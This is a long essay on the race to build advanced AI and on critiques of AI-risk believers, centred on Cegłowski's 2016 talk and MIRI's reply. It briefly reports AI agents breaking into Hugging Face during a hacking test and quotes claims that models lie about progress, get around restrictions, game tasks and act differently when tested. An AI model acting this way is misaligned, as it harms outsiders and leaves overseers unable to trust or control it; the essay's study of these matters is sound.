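Anthropic began in 2021, when Amodei, his sister Daniela and other researchers left OpenAI. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) bases the case for building advanced AI more on research than on competition with rivals. It argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that many safety methods work only on large models. Researchers who never work with such models could spend years on the wrong problems. The company acknowledged a difficult trade-off, since this kind of safety research might hasten the arrival of dangerous systems.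 Legg had made a similar point in his objection to Yudkowsky in 2008.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay about the dangers of AI, Amodei again argued that powerful AI was inevitable. If one company did not build it, he argued, others would do so almost as fast, and if all the companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. By September 2026, Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

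Some technologists apply the argument to rival countries as well as rival companies. In his 2024 essay Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead by building quickly and denying its adversaries advanced chips, then offer to share the benefits with countries that joined it. Andreessen called a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk of all and offered Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy as the answer: "We win, they lose." The two men agree about who should be ahead, but Amodei wants the lead partly to manage a technology he thinks is dangerous, while Andreessen sees little to fear from AI apart from a Chinese victory.

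### When joining the race lowers the risk

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A careless lab is alone in developing superintelligence and has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful lab, with a 10 per cent chance of causing one, decides to join. It has a 25 per cent chance of finishing first, and only the lab that finishes first matters. The total risk becomes

(0.75 × 20%) + (0.25 × 10%) = 15% + 2.5% = 17.5%.

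The careful lab has lowered the risk by 2.5 percentage points, even though it will probably lose. But this assumes that the careless lab behaves as it would have alone. If the new competition makes both labs hurry and adds 3 points to each one's risk, the total is 20.5 per cent, and the world would have been safer if the careful lab had stayed out. Joining raises the total risk whenever competition adds more than 2.5 points to each lab's risk.

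The 2.5 points are the newcomer's chance of winning (25 per cent) multiplied by the gap between the two labs' risks (10 points). Founders could easily be wrong about the gap. If the careful lab's true risk is 18 per cent, joining lowers the total by only half a point, and even slight extra haste would cancel the gain. Founders could also overrate their chance of winning. In either case the benefit shrinks, but the pressure on the other lab may be just as great, because that lab reacts to how strong its rival looks.

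Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied where such pressure comes from in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. A team with no enmity therefore values a rival's safe AI as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory no better than disaster.

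Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth at most about *s* − *d* to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore holds back only if

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*.

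The leader's maximum level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.9, it can choose 90 per cent safety, which leaves a 10 per cent risk. If a new team enters and the lead shrinks to 0.8, the risk doubles to 20 per cent. This increase of 10 percentage points is four times the increase that would have made joining a mistake in the earlier illustration. But if enmity also fell to 0.8, the leader could choose complete safety and leave no risk.

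More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If teams' capabilities are spread evenly at random over a range, the gap between the best two is on average a third of the range when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams and increasing the enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that teams take more risk when they know more about one another's capabilities, so the AI industry's practice of publishing test scores may add to the danger.

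In the model, a team's carefulness depends on its position, while the founders of careful labs see it as part of their character. In real people it depends on both, and a lab whose staff would rather lose than cause a disaster can resist some pressure. A lone team in the model takes no risk because it has nothing to gain by hurrying, whereas the lone lab in the illustration starts with a 20 per cent risk. New labs are likely to do harm if most of the danger comes from racing, but a careful newcomer has more to offer if most of it comes from ignorance or indifference that a lab would have even without rivals.

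The model also gives some support to Amodei's coalition, since a larger lead leaves more room for caution. But the democracies would have to use some of their lead to work on safety, and under Andreessen's advice to go as fast as possible they would use none of it that way. OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival addresses enmity, because a lab that sees another's success as its own has less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI decides which projects are safety-conscious and share its values, which weakens the promise. Altman (2026) did not repeat the promise in *Our principles*, published eight years later. He wrote that no lab could ensure a good future alone, and that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could lower enmity across the industry, though it commits OpenAI to less than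 the earlier promise did.

### Every lab can say it of the others

Suppose four labs are equally likely to finish first, and each believes that its own risk is 10 per cent and that each rival's is 20. Each calculates that joining the race lowers the total risk from 20 per cent to 17.5, and so it joins. Their beliefs cannot all be true. If each lab is right about itself, its rivals also carry a risk of only 10 per cent, and it had little safety to add. If the labs are instead right about their rivals, all four carry a risk of 20 per cent, and each lab's entry only increased the competitive pressure.

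Something like this has happened. Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, took the danger seriously from the start. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to build AI first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, left to start Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each company has talented people who say they care about safety, and more labs are competing to build the technology than in 2015.

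There was also distrust among OpenAI's founders. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk to object to a plan for a company that would have given him a path to absolute control of AGI. In the same message, preserved in The Tech Emails Files, they said they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They were applying to Musk the argument that had justified founding OpenAI to keep power from Hassabis.

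Despite this objection, one lab could really be more careful than the rest. But its founder's confidence is weak evidence of that, because founders of careless labs would make the same calculation and be confident too. An outsider would want evidence that does not depend on a founder's opinion of their own lab, such as independent tests of its models or rules that it cannot change when they become inconvenient. Critics already use OpenAI's early promises in this way. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman's 2015 email at length and describes the company's founding as an attempt to solve the problem of AGI development driven by profit.

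### Damage along the way

The calculations so far include only the harm from a final catastrophe. Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) is about the harm labs do while trying to build a superintelligence. Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to build one. But he argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about whom they hurt along the way.

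His main example is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Newport blamed the experiment's designers. In his view, they took a common kind of software, gave it dangerous features, removed restrictions and contained it poorly, because they wanted a good result on a test they saw as a step towards superintelligence. He compared this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would finish the course without crashing.

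The break-in shows that a lab's tests can harm outsiders now. Newport's explanation for it is an inference. He mentioned that OpenAI may have wanted to impress investors before going public, but his conversations with people connected to the labs persuaded him that belief in a superintelligent future does more to explain the labs' recklessness. Those conversations are not public, so readers cannot check how well they support his explanation. Commercial haste would also explain a poorly contained test.

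A reader replied under the essay that companies must test what their agents can do when left alone, since rivals, criminals or governments will use such agents anyway. This is a smaller version of the founders' argument, and it is a good reason to run the test, though not without adequate barriers. Newport wanted the labs to make useful products and follow ordinary rules for safe research. He did not expect them to reform themselves, so he wanted outside intervention. He added that slowing these companies would not stop AI in general, since programs that study proteins or drive cars depend little on large language models.

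The same reader disputed Newport's claim that superintelligence is far off, and pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The best models scored below 1 per cent in March 2026, and the reader thought that models had completely solved the test by September. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that month that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Progress this fast makes it risky to be sure that superintelligence is many breakthroughs away. But Newport's complaint about recklessness does not depend on his forecast, because a lab that cannot contain its present agents is even more worrying if superintelligence is close.

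### How the labs defend being at the front

People at the labs reply that a careful company can do good without finishing first. It may change how its rivals behave. In the illustration above, suppose that the careful lab's example persuades the careless one to cut its risk from 20 per cent to 17. The total becomes

(0.75 × 17%) + (0.25 × 10%) = 15.25%.

Joining would then be worthwhile unless competition added more than 4.75 points to each lab's risk, nearly twice the earlier limit.

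Anthropic's staff call this hoped-for effect a "race to the top". In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This order is consistent with Anthropic having influenced its rivals, but they might have acted anyway, because the British government was pressing AI companies to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit and outside researchers were promoting the idea. The policies were also voluntary, so a company under pressure could weaken its own.

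A leading lab can also influence governments. Its staff see what the newest models can do before officials do, and when it supports a rule, other companies find it harder to claim that nobody could comply. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Critics suspect labs of seeking rules that suit them, and officials can get advice from universities and nonprofits, which have less money at stake. But those advisers usually cannot examine an unreleased model unless a lab gives them access or a law requires it to.

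The argument from research is the strongest, because a dangerous tendency that appears only in the most capable models has to be studied in those models. But safety research can also intensify the race to build AI. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI from human judgements about which of two behaviours was better, because they wanted a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models follow instructions, which helped turn them into ChatGPT. The success of ChatGPT drew far more money and competitors into the field. The need for research is a reason to work with the most advanced models, but it does not require a lab to release them or to try to build the next one first.

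## The charge of grandiosity and how engineers have argued over it

In the summer of 2015, effective altruists held a weekend conference at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California. Cat Lavigne, one of the organisers, told the audience that everyone in the room was trying hard to work out how to save the world. The journalist Dylan Matthews, who sympathised with the movement, opened *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (Vox, 2015) with her remark and explained why the event had worried him.

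Matthews credited effective altruists with saving lives by pushing donors towards charities with evidence of results. But he thought the movement had become very white, very male and full of people from the technology industry, and that its priorities had begun to reflect its members' interests. It had started with global poverty and was moving towards AI research. He admitted that he might be overgeneralising, but wrote that computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. Several people at the conference called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison, which is roughly what Bostrom's calculation of future lives implies.

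A few months later, someone who had worried about AI since the early days answered Matthews on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer had been studying genetics and economics in those days, and remembered the first people to take up the idea as mainly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers. Computer scientists, if anything, had resisted it. Almost everyone the writer knew who was especially worried had first expected to do good in some other way, such as reducing poverty or the suffering of farm animals, so they did not need AI to feel useful. The belief had also made many of them anxious and despondent. They saw no clear way to solve the problem, and most thought they were unqualified to look for one.

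These are one person's memories, but they are evidence against the claim that programmers invented the danger to suit themselves. They are weaker evidence against Matthews's description of a 2015 conference. Philosophers may have come up with the idea of the danger, and programmers may have liked it later because it gave their skills a grander purpose. Despair doesn't rule out heroism either, since many heroic stories are about people fighting terrible odds.

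The reply also argued that if chefs and musicians had raised the alarm, critics would have said that they knew nothing about computers. Someone who dismisses experts as biased and everyone else as ignorant can never learn of a danger from anyone. People close to a technology usually notice its dangers first, as physicists did with nuclear weapons. The reply also repeated a remark that computer science graduates who wanted money and glory would do better to take a well-paid job in business and give away some of the salary than to work on AI safety. That was a fair point in 2015, before AI research became so lucrative.

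### Cegłowski's arguments about AI

A year later Maciej Cegłowski made the charge at length to fellow programmers in a talk at the Web Camp conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He published the text on his website as *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People".

Cegłowski began with the physicists who worried, before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, that the explosion could destroy the world by starting a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. Their calculation showed a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski said they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. He thought the study of the mind, by contrast, was about where alchemy had been in the seventeenth century.

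He criticized the argument in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he reduced to six premises. Minds exist. They arise from ordinary physics, so a machine could in principle have one. Many kinds of mind are possible, and nothing suggests that humans are near the upper limit. Computers can still become much smaller and faster. An electronic mind would work at the speed of its hardware, tens of thousands of times faster than a brain. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself to pursue them better.

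To show where these premises lead, Cegłowski imagined engineers building a robot to tell jokes. The robot becomes clever enough to help with its own design, and over a weekend it improves itself repeatedly. On Monday it tells the engineers a joke and they die laughing, as does everyone else soon after. The robot is only trying to be funny, not to hurt anyone. Cegłowski said he was telling the story to vaccinate his listeners against the argument.

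He then offered two ways to judge it, using the example of people in robes who come to the door and say a UFO will arrive in two years. Taking the inside view means judging their claim by its own arguments, which may be brilliant. Taking the outside view means judging it by how similar claims and claimants have fared, and people in robes who live in a remote compound and predict a UFO's arrival have a poor record. Cegłowski thought the case for superintelligence failed on both views.

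In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, answered Cegłowski point by point in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI counted 11 arguments he had made about AI and 11 about the people who worry about it. It thought he had explained Bostrom well, with some minor errors. For example, Bostrom had claimed only that self-improvement would help with many different goals, not that every intelligent machine would want to improve itself.

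Cegłowski gave several arguments that intelligence does not bring power. Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats, and a new AI on a server would also have no body with which to move the cat. Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would take centuries for anyone there to make a microchip, because they would lack the civilisation that makes their knowledge useful. MIRI replied that an AI with an internet connection could trade shares, rent computers, and hire somebody to put the cat in the carrier. People are also easier to persuade than cats, because they act on ideas. Nor would an AI have to be isolated like the stranded designers, since its owners could run many copies that shared whatever any of them learned and started with everything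 humanity had written down. MIRI's arguments were stronger, although even a thousand copies of a brilliant AI would need a factory to make chips.

Cegłowski also doubted that a clever machine would pursue a simple goal without limit. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold the orthogonality thesis, that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Their best-known example is an AI that turns the whole world into paper clips. Cegłowski replied that complex minds probably have complex motives, and that this AI might prefer to write poems about paper clips. He also suggested that it might be idle, like his cleverest acquaintance, a former roommate who did nothing but smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*. MIRI answered that a corporation organises thousands of people in complicated ways for the simple purpose of raising its own value. It added that developers have little reason to build an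 idle AI, because customers pay for software that gets things done. MIRI agreed that an AI with limited ambitions would be safer, but said that researchers would first have to learn how to make one.

Cegłowski expected any self-improvement by an AI to be slow. The successful AI of 2016 came from feeding enormous amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, and he saw no part of such a network that a machine could keep adjusting to make itself smarter, except by training on more data. He compared this to a surgeon being unable to operate on the part of her own brain that is good at surgery. Children need years among other people before they can do much, and he thought humans might similarly have to look after an AI for decades.

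MIRI mentioned AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which was about two years old when it played the 33-year-old champion Lee Sedol. It also did a calculation. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 250 days a year has

20 × 250 × 20 = 100,000 consultations

in a 20-year career. By MIRI's estimate, about as many people use Britain's National Health Service every 3.6 hours, so one year of its records would hold some 50,000 years of a single doctor's experience. Records leave out much of what a doctor learns from being in the room. Still, a machine that can read them all has no need to grow up at a child's pace.

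One of Cegłowski's arguments supports the other side, since a very powerful AI would be software, and people have more reason to worry about it if most software is faulty. He said that programmers can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing flawless ethics into a machine that keeps redesigning itself. MIRI agreed, and said that researchers should therefore look for designs that survive mistakes, such as systems that take on limited tasks and let people correct them.

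### What he said about the believers

Cegłowski asked what kind of person the belief produces, and his first complaint was grandiosity. He quoted a passage in which Bostrom imagines the happiness of each future life as a single teardrop, and calculates that the tears could refill the Earth's oceans every second for longer than the universe has existed. Cegłowski said that a 20-year-old programmer who takes this seriously must conclude that AI research matters more than malaria, war or hungry children. Communist leaders had told their people something similar, that everyday life would improve once the world had been put right. MIRI replied that people should start out doubtful that they live at a turning point in history, but that enough evidence should persuade them, since there have been turning points before, such as the invention of agriculture.

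Cegłowski then moved from grandiosity to megalomania. He argued that if a superintelligence is going to take over the world, clever people can tell themselves that they should take it over first. He quoted Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who had told President Obama that some of the young men building AI hoped it would spare them "all the messy stuff like politics and society". MIRI largely agreed about the danger. It said overconfident developers could do great harm, and that the first very capable systems should have modest goals because these are easier to get right.

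Cegłowski called the resulting morality "comic book ethics", in which a few lone heroes save everyone through technology and clever thinking. He said the industry was full of rich men who thought they were Batman, and that none of them wanted to be Robin. The description fits the heroic responsibility in Yudkowsky's novel fairly well, since Harry will not leave any part of the job to a teacher. MIRI said it wanted many more researchers to work on the problem and did not mind who got the credit. Someone who wants the world saved should be glad whoever does it, so resentment at a stranger's success is probably a sign of wanting fame.

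He also thought that enthusiasts admired outlandish ideas because they seemed to show courage. MIRI disagreed, observing that researchers paid more attention to Bostrom than to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects to live forever, even though Kurzweil's predictions are wilder.

### The comparison with religion

Cegłowski said that belief in superintelligence "is a form of religion". In his account, the imagined AI knows everything and can do anything, and it will be either a loving God or the Devil, depending on how carefully people program it. Atheists can accept the belief because they expect to build this god instead of having to believe in one from the start. The believers say that time is short and the fate of the world is at stake, and they ask for money. He counted four ways people might live forever. The AI could repair their bodies, copy their brains into a computer, or reconstruct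 the dead from other people's memories. If the world is a simulation, whoever runs it might restore people from a backup.

The comparison suits the teenage Yudkowsky, who offered his readers an interim meaning of life, but it fits the wider debate less well. Every campaign against an emergency, including a vaccination drive, involves urgency, high stakes and appeals for money. The promise of a greatly extended life comes mostly from people who look forward to advanced AI, while many who fear it would like nobody to build it for a long time. MIRI pointed out that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that people have to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart.

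They can also ask whether believers will name something that would change their minds. MIRI named five of its beliefs and said that it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it gave up any one of them:

- A mind can become more powerful without becoming kinder.
- Other things being equal, more computing ability brings more power.
- AI can use that ability to improve itself, with its abilities doubling in a time closer to weeks than to years.
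- Companies have strong financial reasons to build machines that act on their own to achieve a set goal.
- Human empathy relies partly on special features of the brain that a machine could do without.

All five are about minds, machines and markets, and evidence could count against several of them. An unshakeable faith would not come with such a list. But people can list conditions for giving up a belief and then find reasons to keep it when the conditions are met, so how MIRI responds to new evidence matters more than the list.

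People were still making the comparison ten years later. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated Cegłowski's main points without mentioning any reply to them.

### The alleged feedback between the believer and the machine

Cegłowski thought the most harmful social effect of the fear was what he called "AI cosplay", after the hobby of dressing up as fictional characters. Bostrom's book lists six skills an AI would need to take over the world: making itself more intelligent, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. Cegłowski said believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be working through this list themselves. His main example was Altman, who wanted to reinvent cities and, according to Cegłowski, was working behind the scenes to influence that year's American election. Cegłowski had also seen some members of the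 rationalist community call people they thought ineffective "non-player characters", the term for the background figures in a video game.

Cegłowski alleged a feedback loop. An ambitious person tries to imagine a mind far more intelligent than his own. He has no example to study, so he imagines a stronger version of himself that always has a plan and treats other people as instruments. Since he admires intelligence, he tries to behave more like this imagined mind. His friends do the same, and being surrounded by clever people who scheme for power seems to confirm that intelligence leads to scheming. He becomes more afraid of superintelligent machines and more determined to act. Cegłowski compared such people to boys camping in the garden who shine a torch in their tent and mistake their own shadows for a monster.

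The story is plausible, but Cegłowski supported it only with the example of Altman and a piece of slang. Altman might have sought influence even if he had never heard of superintelligence, as many successful founders do. A researcher could test the story by checking whether people became more manipulative after they came to fear AI, compared with people in similar jobs who did not fear it. Neither side offered such a comparison. MIRI said only that it was not clear that people interested in AI safety differed from other programmers and engineers in this respect. It added that nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear safety based on whether they liked the temperament of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

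A second kind of feedback could work through money, regardless of anyone's personality. In a 2026 Hacker News discussion of Cegłowski's talk, the commenter ctoth argued that people had learned that more computing power makes AI more capable, and could not unlearn it. Another commenter, mbgerring, replied that vast data centres were being built because a few very rich people were convinced AI was inevitable. On this account, their belief pays for the machines, whose abilities then seem to confirm it. Both commenters could be right, since the discovery made large models possible and investors' beliefs still affected how fast they were built. If people who fear a dangerous AI have the money to build one, there is reason to worry even if their original fear was unfounded.

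### Whether arguments can replace impressions

The two sides disagreed most deeply about how much an arguer's character should count. MIRI accepted that it is reasonable to be suspicious at first of an idea that sounds mad. But it said that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that once someone has examined an argument, knowing who made it adds little. For example, a homeowner who cannot read a wiring diagram has to rely on the electrician's reputation, but an engineer can check the diagram herself. MIRI added that its side did well even on appearances, and named scientists who were concerned about AI risk, such as Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton.

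Cegłowski had already given a reason this might fail. He cited an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander described reading books by cranks who had rewritten ancient history. Each book convinced Alexander until he read the rebuttal, which convinced him too. Because the books contradicted one another, he concluded that his feeling of being convinced was not worth much. Cegłowski recognised himself in this, because as a young man he had listened to a radio programme about UFOs on dark roads in Vermont and expected aliens to abduct him.

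Most people cannot evaluate some of Bostrom's premises, however closely they study them. MIRI conceded that nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so people must rely heavily on abstract argument. But feeling convinced is least reliable as a guide when an argument is long and abstract. Someone who cannot check the premises is right to give some weight to the record of people who have predicted the end of the world, but should give it less weight as tests of real systems replace argument.

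MIRI's main example was Norman Borlaug, the American plant breeder whose high-yielding wheat is often said to have saved a billion lives. If he had predicted this at the start of his career, people taking the outside view would have laughed at him, since almost nobody in history could truthfully have said the same. MIRI argued that anyone who rejects all such predictions will miss the rare person who is right. This is tolerable when that person can easily run experiments to prove the doubters wrong, but it could be fatal when they can't.

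The example is weaker than it looks, because Borlaug could grow his wheat in a field and let doubters measure the harvest. If only one in a thousand people who promise to save a billion lives can do it, a sensible donor disbelieves all of them at first and funds a small trial of the promising ones. The physicists of 1945, whom Cegłowski praised, were in a position closer to MIRI's. They could not test whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere without risking the catastrophe, so they relied on calculation rather than on whether the colleague who raised the question was grandiose.

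MIRI also proposed testing arguments by whether they work better against false claims than against true ones. If a clown says that 2 + 2 = 5, someone can refute him by showing that this implies 0 = 1, but the same move fails if he says that 2 + 2 = 4. Calling him a clown works equally well in both cases. The accusation of grandiosity seems to fail this test, but it can still help people judge how far to trust an alarm.

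### What eagerness can show

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose that someone gives the danger a 5 per cent chance of being real. Then a group of people who long to save the world raise the alarm. Because they are so eager, they would do this with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a new probability of

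(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 ÷ 0.615 ≈ 7%.

The alarm has barely changed anything. Now suppose that it came from people who would much prefer the danger to be imaginary, and who would raise the alarm with probability 0.5 if it were real and only 0.05 if it were not. The new probability is

(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.025 ÷ 0.0725 ≈ 34%.

The first group's eagerness therefore removes most of its alarm's value as evidence, but the alarm still doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before anyone spoke. The alarm would lower the probability below 5 per cent only if the group were more likely to raise it when there was no danger than when there was, and neither Matthews nor Cegłowski claimed that. Silence from the group would be more informative. If the group had looked into the danger and said nothing, the probability would have fallen to about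 1 per cent, because people so eager to find a catastrophe would rarely miss a real one.

A large number of eager people adds less evidence than one might expect. Two groups that reached the same conclusion independently would raise the probability to about 11 per cent, but the second group would add almost nothing if it had read the first group's website. This matters for AI because many of the people who worried about it early had read the same few writers.

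The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the danger. A programmer who enjoys building AI, or who is tired of hearing that other people's work matters more than his, has a motive to believe that all is well, so his confidence is weak evidence too. Cegłowski's arguments about believers are therefore a good reply to anyone who began to worry only because clever people were worried, but they shouldn't change the mind of someone who has checked the argument for the danger or seen the result of an experiment.

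### The hope that it would become normal research

MIRI conceded in 2017, nearly ten years ago, that someone who took up AI safety then might develop a hero complex. But it hoped that "with luck, in ten years it will just feel like normal research", though on some particularly important problems.

In some ways the hope has come true. AI safety is now an ordinary job. People earn salaries at frontier labs and research institutes, where they test models and publish the results. Some work on narrow technical questions that would interest an engineer who never thought about the end of the world. MIRI had pointed to an early example of this approach, a research agenda by Amodei, Chris Olah and others that focused on problems in present and near-future systems. A larger field should also make it harder to feel like Batman, because if 10,000 people work on a problem, each can see that many others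 would carry on without them.

Experiments have become possible too. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about and untestable with the technology of the time. Researchers can now give a capable model a chance to cheat on a task or evade a restriction, and record what it does. These experiments cannot show what a superintelligence would do, but researchers can use them to test predictions about particular kinds of misbehaviour.

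MIRI has moved in the opposite direction. In *The Problem*, a later statement of its position, it says that human extinction is the default outcome if governments do not step in to halt the development of the technology. Most researchers do not spend their careers asking governments to halt the development of what they study. In September 2026 even Amodei, who builds the technology, was asking the industry to slow down. The daily work may feel normal to many who do it, but the public argument about it is as dramatic as it was in 2016.

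### Programmers return to the talk in 2026

The talk drew 580 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in December 2016 and 248 in November 2018. It drew another long discussion there on 1 June 2026, after the user thoughtpeddler posted it again as *Superintelligence* (2026). Commenters are self-selected and mostly use pseudonyms, so the thread shows which arguments programmers found worth making but not how many agreed with each.

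Many commenters went straight to Cegłowski's example of the cat. One, called emtel, pointed out that owners get their cats into carriers almost entirely because they are cleverer than the cats, and that a person can move even a tiger by drugging its food. Another added that zookeepers do better still, by spending months training the tiger to walk into the crate for its meals. A defender of Cegłowski objected that all of these were brute force, and emtel asked what wouldn't be. Someone else answered that it would be learning the cat's language and reasoning with it. By that standard, humans have never used intelligence on an animal, so defending Cegłowski's example this way makes it irrelevant to whether superior intelligence is dangerous.

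A commenter called holmesworcester praised the talk as a rare critique based on an understanding of the case it attacked, then listed its arguments with a short answer to each. Another, socalgal2, went through nearly all of them and repeatedly wrote that they were not arguments against superintelligence. This commenter considered grandiosity and megalomania real faults but thought they had no bearing on whether superintelligence was possible. Both had arrived at the position MIRI held nine years before, as had smaudet, who returned to the example of the atomic bomb and observed that the physicists had calculations to reassure them, whereas nobody has done an equivalent calculation for AI.

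Others thought the talk still held up. The commenter stared often recommended it because, in stared's view, people raised in a Jewish or Christian culture tend to picture AGI as a god who will judge them. But tim333 had heard only sceptics compare AGI to a god, and said that most people who expect AGI imagine something like a chess computer that can also do other kinds of thinking. The commenter api remembered an earlier fear, that tiny self-copying machines would devour the planet, and said that very intelligent people can defend absurd ideas better than anyone else. Even so, api thought AI was already dangerous, through propaganda, surveillance and help with making weapons. The commenter jjulius thought the best part of the talk was Cegłowski's warning that manipulation by the technology elite would provoke a public backlash.

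Someone also argued for caution with a wager. If the fear is groundless, humanity loses little by being careful, but if it is justified, carelessness could kill everyone. OkayPhysicist asked in reply why anyone who accepted this reasoning had not become a monk, since Pascal's original argument had the same form. As with Pascal's mugging, this objection works only if the probability of disaster is tiny, though the wager also ignores what would be lost through delay.

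One commenter in the thread, cjcole, complained that Cegłowski's talk treated everyone alarmed by AI as a believer in a godlike machine. A person with no view about superintelligence could still worry that someone would use AI to design an infectious agent. Cegłowski had said that the pressing problem was how people would use AI to exploit other people, but his language about cults and robes hardly allowed for someone who shared that worry and also feared something worse.

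### Which technical claims have aged badly

Two of Cegłowski's technical claims are now clearly out of date. He said an AI on a server would lack agency in the world and would have to talk people into helping it. Companies now sell AI agents that use computers directly, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without having a body or persuading a human to help. He also said an AI would have to develop at a human pace. Developers now train a model in months on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and can then run as many copies as their computers allow, each with everything the original learned.

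His account of "actual AI" was half right. He said the successes of 2016 came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and so did the large language models of the 2020s. But he took this as a reason to doubt that AI would become dangerously capable, and socalgal2 noted that this argument looked weaker in hindsight. Human data turned out to be less of a limit than he supposed. As tim333 mentioned, DeepMind's later program MuZero learned chess, Go and other games by playing against itself. Developers also now train language models partly on text written by other models.

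Neither Cegłowski nor MIRI has been clearly right about self-improvement. Cegłowski compared an AI that improves itself to a surgeon who operates on her own brain. By 2026, engineers at the frontier labs were using AI agents to help develop the next models, which is closer to what MIRI expected than to what he did. But no lab has reported a program that, like the joke-telling robot, redesigned itself over a weekend and far surpassed its makers. According to tim333, the main obstacle is hardware, because an AI that tried to train a hundred better versions of itself would soon use up the available computers. In *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a contributor recalls that in about 2018 they found it completely implausible that one AI would improve itself within days or months before anything comparable existed. The contributor adds that relying on MIRI's writings, as the contributor understood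 them, would have led to bad predictions.

The alarmists of 2016 also expected an AI to grant wishes with disastrous literalness, like the genie in a folk tale. Current models are usually good at working out what people mean. A commenter called zarzavat concluded that AI had proved easier to align with human wishes than people had feared, and that its users were harder to control than the machines. ToValueFunfetti thought it was too early to say so, because present models flatter their users, lie about their progress, get around restrictions and behave differently when they notice a test. Today's closest equivalent to the genie is probably a model that finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its designers wanted.

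Cegłowski's doubts about definitions and motives remain unresolved. Nobody has a measure of intelligence that would show how far it can rise, and studying a model trained to finish tasks reveals little about what a much more capable one would pursue if left alone. His example of the island of chip designers also still applies, since AI depends on factories, power stations and the people who run them. His webcam argument has held up best, because programmers still cannot build software without serious faults and are now building much more powerful software.

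## The charge that the wish serves money, status and power

Cegłowski accused people who want to save the world of thinking too highly of themselves. Other critics ask what those people gain from that wish. In his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argued that Silicon Valley's billionaires believe in salvation through technology because it lets them treat every problem as one that technology can solve, makes them money and promises an escape from human limits, including death. In his view, their plans for superintelligence and space colonies have little basis in science and give them an excuse to neglect the problems of people alive now.

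Critics often conflate three claims: that warnings about AI advertise it, that the wish to save the world comes with an ideology that ranks future or enhanced people above present ones, and that would-be rescuers want to rule. Each could be true without the others. A salesman could exaggerate the danger of AI without caring about future people, and a sincere longtermist might not want power.

### Whether warnings advertise the product

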